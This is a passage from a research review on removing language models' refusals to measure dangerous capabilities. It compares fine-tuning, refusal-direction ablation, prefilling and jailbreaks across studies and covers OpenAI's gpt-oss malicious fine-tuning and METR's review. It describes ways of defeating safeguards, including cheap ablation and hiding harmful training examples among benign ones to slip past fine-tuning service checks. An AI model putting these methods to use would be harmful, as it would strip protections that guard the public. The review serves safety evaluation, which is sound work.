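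### When there is nothing to recover

The original Llama, which had unlearned nothing and was not one of the 65, reverses the pattern. The best prompt attack raised its accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75, while the best tampering attack raised it only to 0.71. The five-point gain is probably real, since chance would typically move a score by one or two points on a test of about 1,200 questions, but picking the best of several attacks exaggerates the gain a little.

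This is probably because brief fine-tuning helps mainly by undoing earlier training. If that training suppressed nothing, fine-tuning has nothing to restore, but a prompt may still help the model use what it knows better. Evaluators should therefore expect large gains from changing the weights only when they have reason to think earlier training is lowering the score. They have no such reason when they test an ordinary chat model on WMDP and score it by comparing answer letters, because refusals can't affect the result.

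This also limits what we can conclude about refusals from the 64 of 65 result. Refusals lower the compliance rate, c, whereas an unlearned model attempts the questions but gets them wrong, so its validity, v, is low. In the main experiment, fine-tuning raised v. Che and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to test whether it also beats prompts at raising c.

### Nine models and their refusals

Che and colleagues used nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests, several with extra protection against jailbreaks. The ninth was uncensored and complied. They used the same 11 kinds of attack, but fine-tuned on a few dozen examples of compliance instead of biology papers. An automatic grader scored the replies with the StrongREJECT rubric, which doesn't measure whether an answer is correct.

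Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight models that refused. It did worse only on the uncensored model, which had few refusals left to remove, much as the original Llama had no unlearning to undo. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of prompt attacks, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions from only nine models.

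Che and colleagues also tried Cascade, a multi-turn attack from Haize Labs, and fine-tuning did not generally outperform it. They point out that the comparison was uneven because their own attacks had only one turn, and an evaluator could give a fine-tuned model several turns too. Still, for refusals, the claim that fine-tuning is conservative holds for five single-turn prompt attacks but not for Cascade, the strongest conversational attack they tried.

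The claim may also fail if a developer has trained a model to resist fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested two such defences, including TAR, against directional ablation and prefilling. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Both attacks got past the refusals without fine-tuning. Prefilling doesn't change the weights, so an evaluator who had tried only fine-tuning and found the model robust would have missed a simpler attack.

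But a more thorough attempt at fine-tuning usually succeeds even against these defences. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) attacked 21 open models, five of them with published defences, and searched over 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. It accepted only results that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by no more than 10%. Every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack. Without the 10% limit, the search could pick a version that complied but had lost most of its ability. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. Any comparison between fine-tuning and prompt-only attacks therefore depends on how well the evaluator tunes the fine-tuning attack and whether they check for lost ability.

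### Security tasks on small models

Isaac and Gervais compared prompting, edits to activations and fine-tuning on the same three Qwen models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The test had 60 prompts, made up of the 30 defensive security tasks already described, 20 harmless general tasks, and 10 harmful requests outside the security work. The prompt-only method told the model that the work was authorised. "Projection" is their name for deleting a direction from the activations while the model runs.

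| Method | Security score | Security tasks refused | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | 0.46 | 17% | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Authorised-context prompt | 0.47 | 11% | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Projection, one direction | 0.50 | 11% | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Projection, four directions | 0.51 | 9% | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| LoRA on harmless general tasks | 0.50 | 14% | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| LoRA on security tasks | 0.87 | 0% | 0.83 | 0.13 |
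| LoRA to suppress refusals | 0.87 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Deleting one direction raised the security score only slightly, but it raised unsafe compliance with the harmful requests from 0.10 to 0.47, or from 3 to 14 of the 30 replies (ten requests to each of three models). The small gain in the security score is unreliable, because the same method lowered the scores of all three models by 0.08 to 0.12 in an earlier, smaller trial with 26 prompts.

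Isaac and Gervais want a model that helps defenders without helping anyone else, so they treat a rise in unsafe compliance as a drawback. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities wants that rise, because refusals hide what a model can do. By that standard, projection with one direction did best and both kinds of security training did poorly, with about 4 unsafe replies in 30. The training stopped refusals of defensive tasks like those in its examples, but seems to have had little effect on refusals of the requests a danger test would contain. The measure may miss some change, because it counts a reply as unsafe only if it contains procedural language.

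Most of the rise to 0.87, as calculated earlier, came from better answers to tasks the released models already attempted, and the training may have taught the models to give better answers. Isaac and Gervais trained the model on 240 security examples that were similar to the test tasks but not among them, and scored the answers using automatic rules based on a rubric. A model could have learned from the examples what an answer should contain and how to set it out. The version trained "to suppress refusals" had this advantage too, since its training also used 240 authorised security examples.

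The adapter trained on harmless general tasks supports this reading. It raised the general score from 0.74 to 0.88 but the security score only to 0.50. Fine-tuning helped most with the kind of task used in training, as expected if the model was learning the task. Isaac and Gervais also ran four code-repair tasks in which a program checked whether the repair worked. The released model, the authorised-context prompt and single-direction projection each passed one. The two kinds of security training and four-direction projection each passed two. Four tasks are too few to be conclusive, but the large advantage of training on the rubric did not reappear.

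A cleaner test would keep security out of the training examples and use a stronger prompt, because telling a model that the work is authorised is mild compared with the jailbreaks attackers use. Isaac and Gervais say that their public release does not include stronger jailbreaks. Their results show that mild prompting and projection had similarly small effects on the security score, but not how a good jailbreak would compare with fine-tuning.

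### Larger and newer models

The best comparison on larger models is in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025). Murphy, Bowen and colleagues attacked closed models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, through the companies' own fine-tuning services. On the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1, several strong prompt-only attacks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models, while the best fine-tuning attack scored 0.8 or more.

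Murphy and colleagues combined both approaches in that attack by training the model to respond to a particular jailbreak prompt and then using the prompt on it. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples gave GPT-4o a score of only about 0.35, which may be no better than its score with the best prompts. Jailbreaks that worked better alone also tended to work better after training, so an evaluator who can change the weights still has a reason to look for good prompts.

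Plain fine-tuning would probably work better for evaluators inside the company that developed the model, because they face no checks on their training data. Murphy and colleagues hid the harmful examples among a much larger number of harmless ones to get past the companies' checks. Google's service had no such check, and when Murphy and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on harmful examples alone, its score rose by about 50 percentage points.

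None of these scores measures whether the answers were correct. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this and call for better tests of harmful capability. They did run the MMLU exam on four OpenAI models after fine-tuning. Three scored about as well as before, while GPT-4.1 mini scored lower after every kind of fine-tuning.

Other recent work covers larger models but leaves out part of the comparison. Hossain and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 were as easy to alter as smaller models in the same families, but they tried no prompt-only attacks. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports deleting a single refusal direction from a model with 320 billion parameters. Of 799 harmful prompts, the model refused 546 only before the edit and two only after it. The edited model still refused 38% of the StrongREJECT prompts, and the experiment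 measured only refusals, not the quality of the answers. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) compares fine-tuning with jailbreaks on 16 models, which range from under 1 billion to about 70 billion parameters and include three closed models, but its judges label each reply only as safe or unsafe.

No published study appears to have run both strong weight-level attacks and strong prompt-only attacks on a current reasoning model and checked the answers to hazardous questions for correctness. Nikolić and colleagues came closest with Llama 3.1 70B. In their tests, fine-tuning preserved accuracy better than most jailbreaks, but the researchers had created the model's refusals themselves.

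One reason for the gap is that outsiders can't access the weights of the models that refuse most often. *CyberDualEval* (2026) gave ten current models hacking tasks. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate a vulnerability or write an attack that exploits it. Of the three open-weight models, one refused ten times, one refused five times and one never refused. Researchers can edit the open-weight models, but would find almost no refusals to remove on a test like this.

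Researchers outside the companies have had to work around this. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* examined whether its jailbreak understated what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do in chemistry. The researchers had no version without safeguards, so they compared the model's performance on harmless tasks with and without the jailbreak's framing. The average score was 2.85 with it and 2.75 without it. The jailbreak didn't measurably lower performance on those tasks, but this doesn't show how a helpful-only Claude would have done on the dangerous ones.

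Researchers can use public versions of open models in place of a controlled comparison, but the official and uncensored versions may differ in more than refusals, as *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) warns. That paper compares both versions of models such as Gemma 4. Whoever made the uncensored version may also have compressed the weights or changed the prompt format, and either could alter the score.

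Developers have access that outsiders lack. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, for example, had a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 for their agent tasks. They applied the jailbreaks to that version, so their result measures how much the jailbreaks reduce performance, but not how often they would have got past the released model's refusals. Running the same jailbreaks on the released model, with the filters off, would measure that.

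## How much measured success rises

Before OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company trained the larger one to stop refusing. They then trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They call the whole procedure malicious fine-tuning. They also tested a version trained only to stop refusing, so their study gives some idea of how much of a rise in score comes from removing refusals and how much from making the model better at the subject.

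### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, knowledge of machine learning, good reinforcement learning software and the ability to collect specialist training data. The attacker could spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing, which would pay for a lot of further training but not for building a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

Removing refusals costs far less than this budget. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on Llama 2-Chat, and Arditi and colleagues estimated that ablation costs under $5. Most of the money would presumably go toward the second part of the attack, improving the model's performance in a dangerous subject.

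Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%. With light tuning of the settings, the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

For biology, they also trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, and trained it on specialist material, including published question sets and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. This material included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP could no longer be used to test the trained model. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

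OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published alongside the study, covers many of the same tests. Its figures differ slightly because Wallace and colleagues worked on a near-final version of the model.

### Biology with and without refusals

The four main biology tests differ in how much the released model refused:

| Test | What the model has to do | Refusals before training | Expert baseline | Score after all training |
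|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about creating a biological threat | Every question | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Tacit Knowledge | Choose the right option on know-how that experts seldom write down | Few or none | 80% | Below the baseline |
| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix a mistake in a published protocol | None | 54% | Below the baseline |
| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for protocols that are not online | Few or none | 36.4% | Below the baseline |

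The baselines differ in kind. The 80% on Tacit Knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers, while the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench is the score that the top fifth of 12 experts reached. The model did well on Tacit Knowledge by a lower standard. According to OpenAI's model card, every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%. On ProtocolQA, the models also scored below the median expert's 42%.

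Removing refusals had its largest effect on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model had scored zero. By the end of the biology training, the model scored above the expert baseline. That training taught both compliance and biology, so we can't tell from the final score alone how much each contributed. But according to the model card, all the helpful-only versions of gpt-oss seemed able to combine information on all five stages of creating a threat. Removing refusals therefore seems to have been enough to get substantive answers. It is less clear how much browsing and specialist training added.

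The Gryphon scores also depend on an automatic grader, a version of OpenAI's o1-preview model without safeguards. OpenAI adjusted the marking scheme after checking the grader against a biosecurity expert. That makes the marks more credible than ratings of how convincing an answer sounds, but passing a rough expert baseline on written questions does not show that the answers would help someone in a laboratory.

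The model rarely or never refused on the other three tests, so any gains there had to come from something else. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool, so browsing is the likely source of most of the gains on these three tests. The specialist material seems to have helped less, since the model still couldn't match experts at finding mistakes in protocols after being trained on that task.

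The released gpt-oss can already use a browser, so part of the benefit of browsing requires no malicious training. Comparing the released model offline with the fine-tuned model online would overstate the effect of the training, because it would include gains that anyone could get by turning on the browser. OpenAI's Gryphon comparison avoids this by giving both versions a browser.

### The comparison with o3 and other open models

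Besides comparing the fine-tuned gpt-oss with experts, OpenAI compared it with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed model that it had already judged to be below its High threshold in biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. Wallace and colleagues say the two models did about equally well on average on four more tests run by SecureBio. The model card is slightly less favourable to gpt-oss, placing it below o3 in "overall reliability and depth", but SecureBio's assessment also included longer design tasks and questioning by people.

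A second comparison tested whether gpt-oss would add much to the open models that people could already download. The fine-tuned version was generally the strongest, but often by a small margin. It was level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of all three competitors on Gryphon. It was clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench, but so was the released gpt-oss, which suggests that the fine-tuning did not create that lead.

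The competing models had no browser and no malicious fine-tuning, and OpenAI got past their refusals on Gryphon with jailbreak prompts. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates what those models could do. Equal treatment would probably have narrowed gpt-oss's lead, so the difference doesn't weaken their conclusion that the release added little. But it does prevent the Gryphon scores from showing whether fine-tuning elicits more capability from a model than jailbreaking does.

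Wallace and colleagues also checked whether OpenAI's filtering of the original training data had limited gpt-oss's performance on biology. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biological text and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. The researchers gave the same compliance training to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way, and the two models did about equally well on biology. An attacker who restored the missing text might therefore gain little, although the researchers did not try this.

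### Hacking tests with nothing to uncover

In cybersecurity, the released gpt-oss never refused on OpenAI's tests, so removing refusals could not raise its score. Training on hacking challenges appeared to raise the success rate on professional-level challenges slightly, but the gain was within the error bars. According to the model card, the trained version scored three percentage points below o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

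All the models, which date from mid-2025, scored zero on OpenAI's five cyber ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that there were some successes with hints, but the model card says that no model solved a scenario even then.

The training helped little, partly because the browser was of little use. According to a classifier, the trained model did not try to browse in 74% of its runs, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from poor general habits. The model wasted time on slow commands, misread tool output, or gave up on a promising approach too early. Gpt-oss had already received extensive training in this kind of work, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that another round confined to hacking added little.

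The researchers also tried other ways to raise gpt-oss's score. In one, they used supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a predecessor of o3. In another, they had the model propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. No method added more than four percentage points, and none raised gpt-oss to o3's score.

### More attempts

An attacker can also let a model try again. OpenAI's main measure for hacking challenges is pass@12, the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in 12 attempts. To estimate what more attempts would achieve, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results:

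pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α reflects how much the attempts resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. For example, if p is 5%, 12 independent attempts give a 46% chance of at least one success. If α is 0.5, the 12 attempts are equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones, and the chance falls to 16%.

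On this curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for weaknesses, but that hundreds of failures would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. The estimate of 367 is rough because the formula gives every challenge the same chance of success and approaches 100% as attempts increase, whereas a real set may include challenges that the model would never solve.

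Another way to use extra computing is to have the model answer each question several times and take the most common answer. This did not raise the score on multiple-choice biology questions. Voting can remove occasional slips, but it can't help when the model's most common answer is wrong.

### What Wallace and colleagues may have missed

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons an attacker might get better results than they did. Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps. The hacking set, for example, covered cryptography well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents had only a basic browser and terminal, while other researchers have improved results by having one agent plan the work and assign tasks to others. They also didn't train the model further on large amounts of raw text, which might teach it facts that reinforcement learning can't.

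The comparisons are also uncertain. Some error bars span several percentage points, and the ranking of the models changes from one test to another. Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for steps that a real attacker would find difficult. Wallace and colleagues add that test scores don't measure other factors that could matter to an attacker, such as how easily a model can be fine-tuned and how often it makes things up.

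### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method before the release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR saw a description of the training data, transcripts of the tests, and an early draft that applied the method to o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

One urgent recommendation was for OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning, and to state which failures were refusals and which came from a lack of ability. In response, OpenAI added results for the version trained only to comply. Without those results, readers could not have separated the gain from fewer refusals from the gain in ability.

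Several other recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the experts. METR reasoned that this test could therefore determine whether a model counted as High, so a falsely low score on it would be especially serious. OpenAI ran more checks, including one that confirmed the model never refused on ProtocolQA. It also added the training in finding mistakes and built TroubleshootingBench as a second test of the same skill.

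METR and OpenAI give different counts of the recommendations OpenAI adopted. METR says the model card indicated that OpenAI had incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations. In the card, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. The entries in METR's own table add up to eight of its 17, with five of the six urgent ones fully implemented.

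OpenAI and METR must have counted the recommendations differently. If METR had made 17 of the 22, the other two reviewers would have made only five in total, but six of the 12 urgent ones would have to be theirs. OpenAI may have merged or split some recommendations, in which case "nine adopted" and "eight adopted" would refer to different lists.

OpenAI also listed recommendations it had turned down. It did not choose the best of several attempts on every test, because it expected little benefit. It also rejected a proposal to have an open model answer whatever a closed model refused, because its closed models already answered nearly everything on the harmless stand-in tests, apart from Gryphon.

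METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not say what they were. Readers can therefore see that fine-tuning raised some scores, but not whether those scores came close to the thresholds.

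METR's review was designed to consider only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not judge whether the release was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft.

METR also points out that the assumptions about the attacker omit a plausible case. A biology company might do extensive training for legitimate reasons and publish the weights, and other people could then start from those weights.

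### Compliance and knowledge by model size

The gpt-oss study covers one model in depth. Dombrowski and colleagues applied the same simple tests to two families of models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the table gives their results for biology. "Accuracy" is the score on WMDP, and "compliance" is the share of 283 separate harmful requests that the model answered. The last two columns show accuracy multiplied by compliance, which is the measure of effective dangerous capabilities described earlier. Refusals were removed by directional ablation, except in the rows marked with an asterisk, where they were removed by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers.

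| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Llama 8B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Llama 405B* | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
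| Qwen 0.5B* | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Except for the smallest Qwen model, accuracy changes by at most 0.02 in every row, so nearly all of the rise in both the Qwen and Llama families comes from greater compliance.

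Descriptions of the compliance questions conflict. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a summary for a general audience, describes them as WMDP questions rewritten without answer options. If so, both halves of the product would concern the same subject matter. The full paper says that a language model wrote new questions from a list of topics. This account is probably correct, because it is much more detailed and gives the number of questions in each subject.

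After the same fine-tuning, the products for the five Llama models in the table rose steadily with size, from 0.33 to 0.47, 0.53, 0.64 and 0.68. The 70B model's higher score of 0.81 came from ablation, so it is not directly comparable with the 405B model's 0.68. Dombrowski and colleagues could not produce a good ablated version of the 405B model.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between the released and altered versions widens as models grow. The gap is wider for the largest models than for the smallest, though it doesn't widen at every step, and the reasons differ between model families. For Llama, greater knowledge explains only part of the widening. Between the ablated 1B and 8B models, accuracy rose by about a third and compliance by nearly half. The 1B model scored low partly because it still refused a third of the requests after ablation.

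For Qwen, the gap widened mostly because the larger released models refused more. From 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the product for the released models fell by 0.33, while the product after ablation rose by 0.22, from 0.60 to 0.82. A wide gap can therefore mean that a model has a lot of knowledge, that its developer trained it thoroughly to refuse, or both.

For example, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 are about equally accurate on WMDP and comply almost every time after ablation, so an attacker would get about the same from either. Their gaps are 0.50 and 0.66 respectively, because before ablation Llama 3.1 complied with 39% of the biology requests and Llama 3.3 with 18%.

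Removing refusals can also lower the score. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen complied with 74% of the requests before fine-tuning and 51% after, while its accuracy fell from 0.51 to 0.45. The model refused few requests to begin with, and the fine-tuning mostly damaged it. Ablation failed on this model because no direction controlled refusals without also affecting its answers to harmless requests.

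Measured success can rise even when no one is trying to remove refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 safe exchanges, in many of which the assistant explicitly refused a harmful request. Compliance in the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 0% to 86%, more than the 73% it reached after training on harmful examples. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on harmless biology to improve its performance may therefore also remove some of its refusals, and should measure compliance before attributing the whole gain to greater skill in biology.

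### Why publish both scores

If a released model scores near zero and an altered version scores 0.8, each figure is misleading by itself. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test and report both. "Mitigation" here covers refusals and outside filters. The score without them shows what is at stake if they fail, and the score with them shows how well they work. Taken together, the two scores lead to different decisions:

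| | The released model reliably refuses | The released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Little dangerous ability without safeguards** | Low risk, probably even with open weights | Probably safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **Dangerous ability without safeguards** | Possibly safe as a restricted online service, but not with open weights | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

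Bowen and colleagues illustrate the argument with four commercial models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the released models' scores on WMDP's chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70% to 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. They then asked the models open-ended harmful questions. GPT-4o complied with about half of them and the other three with 10% to 15%. The researchers needed both sets of scores to see that o1 and GPT-4o appeared equally knowledgeable but differed greatly in how well they refused.

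The illustration is weaker than the argument. The harmful set had only 39 questions, so 10% to 15% is about four to six answers. Whether a model counts as dangerous also depends on the threshold. If 60% on WMDP is too high, o1 and GPT-4o count as dangerous, but if anything up to 80% is acceptable, none of the four models does. Bowen and colleagues present both cases without defending either threshold. METR had the same difficulty with OpenAI's unpublished thresholds, since nobody can base a decision on a pair of scores without knowing what score is too high.

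One objection is that developers don't need both scores, since a model is safe if it is harmless without safeguards or if its safeguards are reliable. Bowen and colleagues reply that both scores also help with planning. A low refusal rate in a harmless model is a warning about the next model, and a developer whose model has a high refusal rate still has to know how bad a failure would be. The second reason is the more persuasive for open-weight models, because anyone can remove their refusals.

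Another objection is that a version without refusals would be a target for theft. Bowen and colleagues answer that strict security can manage this risk. They also accept that some results are too sensitive to publish. A company could then say publicly only whether the model crossed a threshold, and give the details to a government institute in confidence. They want such institutes to be able to test the unsafeguarded versions themselves.

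### What developers do

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed published evaluations in March 2025, few companies had reported both scores. OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but did not say how often these versions still refused. Google had reported dangerous-capability results only for the released Gemini 1.5. Meta had described some of its hacking tests as "without guardrails", but the models in those tests still refused requests. Outside evaluators, including METR and the UK government's institute, had mostly tested released versions.

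The vague labels are a problem because a helpful-only model is rarely just a version saved from earlier in training. Bowen and colleagues note that companies may train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, in which case no earlier version without refusals exists and someone has to make one. Some attempts remove more refusals than others, as the range of refusal rates after ablation shows. A score from a "helpful-only" version is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many refusals remained.

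Developers have since used these versions more often, though not consistently. OpenAI says it has also used the compliance training from gpt-oss to make helpful-only versions of other recent models, including the one behind ChatGPT agent. By 2026, Anthropic had a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, which Zhu and colleagues used for their agent tasks. But Meta tested its open-weight Code World Model, and the open models used for comparison, without removing their refusals.

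### When scores rise

The table below compares the results from OpenAI and from Dombrowski and colleagues with those of two 2026 studies described earlier. The figures for valid answers come from Kabir and Tiganj, and those for security tasks come from Isaac and Gervais. Where a study tried several methods, the table gives the highest score unless noted. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Test format | Initial refusal rate | Score before | Score after |
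|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Written answers on biological threats (Gryphon) | 100% | 0 | Above about 0.20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Professional hacking challenges | 0% | Slightly below the later score | Gain within the error bars |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple-choice biology, scored by likelihood | Can't register | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Compliance multiplied by WMDP accuracy | 100% | 0.00 | 0.73 |
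| Qwen2.5 72B | Compliance multiplied by WMDP accuracy | 79% | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Valid written answers to harmful requests | 76% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Valid written answers to harmful requests | 77% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Three small Qwen models | Written defensive security tasks | 17% | 0.46 | 0.50 after ablation, 0.87 after security training |

Removing refusals raises scores a lot when the released model refused most of the questions and the test counted a refusal as zero. Scores barely change if the model was already answering or the scoring method ignores refusals. The test's format affects the gain more than its subject does, as the same Llama model gains 0.01 on multiple-choice biology and 0.73 when the measure includes its willingness to answer harmful requests about biology.

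This pattern arises because removing refusals adds answers only to questions the model had been refusing. Even if it got all of them right, its score could not rise by more than the initial refusal rate. The gain from the security training in the last row exceeds that limit because the training also improved answers to tasks the models already attempted.

An evaluator can use this limit before altering the model. If the released model refuses 2% of a test, removing its refusals can add at most two percentage points, and a low score almost certainly has another cause. The count has to include soft refusals, or the limit will be too low.

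## Whether the score limits what a misuser could extract

An evaluator who removes a model's refusals and records a score of 30% has directly established that someone with the same access could get at least 30%. But deciding whether to release the model requires an upper limit on what anyone in a certain group of attackers could get. Testing supports such a limit only with extra assumptions, and evaluators can check only some of them.

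### Lower bounds and ceilings

Let A be an attacker class, meaning everyone with a certain level of access, skill, data and budget. Let S(a) be the score that attack a would get from the model on a particular test. The ceiling for the class is the best score across all the attacks open to it:

U(A) = max S(a), over every attack a open to A

The evaluator tries some of these attacks. None can score above U(A), so the best score the evaluator finds is a lower bound on U(A). Trying more attacks can raise this bound, but the evaluator can't tell how far it is below U(A) unless the score reaches 100%.

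In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on typical examples of a task, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A reasonable prompt must not supply the capability itself. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional would is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. Showing that a model lacks a capability is hard under this definition, because a prompt that reveals the capability may be hard to find.

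Someone who has the weights can also write prompts without changing the weights. Every attack available to people with only prompt access (class P) is therefore available to people with the weights (class W), so U(W) is at least as high as U(P) if the two groups have the same skill and budget.

A refusal-removed model can score lower than the best prompt does on the original model. Removing refusals is only one of the attacks open to class W. The resulting score and U(P) are both at most U(W), but either could be the higher of the two. If U(W) is 0.80 and U(P) is 0.70, a poorly done ablation could still score 0.55.

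The difference between the two has a useful breakdown. Let S₀(p) be the released model's score with prompt p, and S₁(p) the altered model's score with the same prompt. If p* is the best prompt for the released model and q is the prompt the evaluator used on the altered one, then

U(P) − S₁(q) = [S₀(p*) − S₁(p*)] + [S₁(p*) − S₁(q)]

The first difference, S₀(p*) − S₁(p*), compares the two models on the same prompt. It is positive if removing refusals damaged the model, and negative if the released model still sometimes refuses. The second, S₁(p*) − S₁(q), compares the two prompts on the altered model. It is negative if disguising the request as a jailbreak lowers the score (the jailbreak tax), and positive if p* gives better instructions than q. The altered model's score, S₁(q), is an upper estimate for prompt-only misuse if the two differences add up to zero or less.

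Suppose an altered model scores 0.60 with a plain prompt. An attacker finds a jailbreak that doesn't reduce the quality of the model's answers and makes it reason more carefully. With this jailbreak, the released model scores 0.66 and the altered one would score 0.70. The brackets are −0.04 (0.66 − 0.70) and +0.10 (0.70 − 0.60), so the evaluator's score is 0.06 too low. The score is too low because the evaluator didn't look for a good prompt to use on the altered model, not because removing refusals damaged it.

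### Why evaluators use the score anyway

OpenAI treats a helpful-only model's score as an upper limit on what a misuser could extract from a closed model. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 as an "upper-bound proxy" for what someone could achieve by jailbreaking o3 or by splitting a harmful request into questions that look safe.

There is a good argument that the score does limit what a misuser could extract. The helpful-only version has much the same knowledge and skill as the released one, and nobody has to trick it. A jailbreak uses part of the prompt for the trick, which usually makes the answer worse. If the developer removed the refusals cleanly, both brackets should therefore be negative. Experiments mostly support this. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested, although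 a prompt attack did better on the original Llama.

The strongest jailbreak that Zhu and colleagues knew of barely reduced the accuracy of Anthropic's models. A perfectly made helpful-only model would score about the same as a model jailbroken this way, so any flaw in the evaluator's work would put the score below what a misuser could extract. If jailbreaks always reduced accuracy by a third, the evaluator would have a margin for some damage from refusal removal and some careless prompting.

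The helpful-only score is a fair upper estimate of what people who can only send prompts could extract, but only if the altered model answers nearly every question on the test and does about as well as the original on matching harmless questions. Testers also have to give it the same tools and number of attempts as an attacker would give the released model, and write prompts with as much care.

### How an attacker could beat the score

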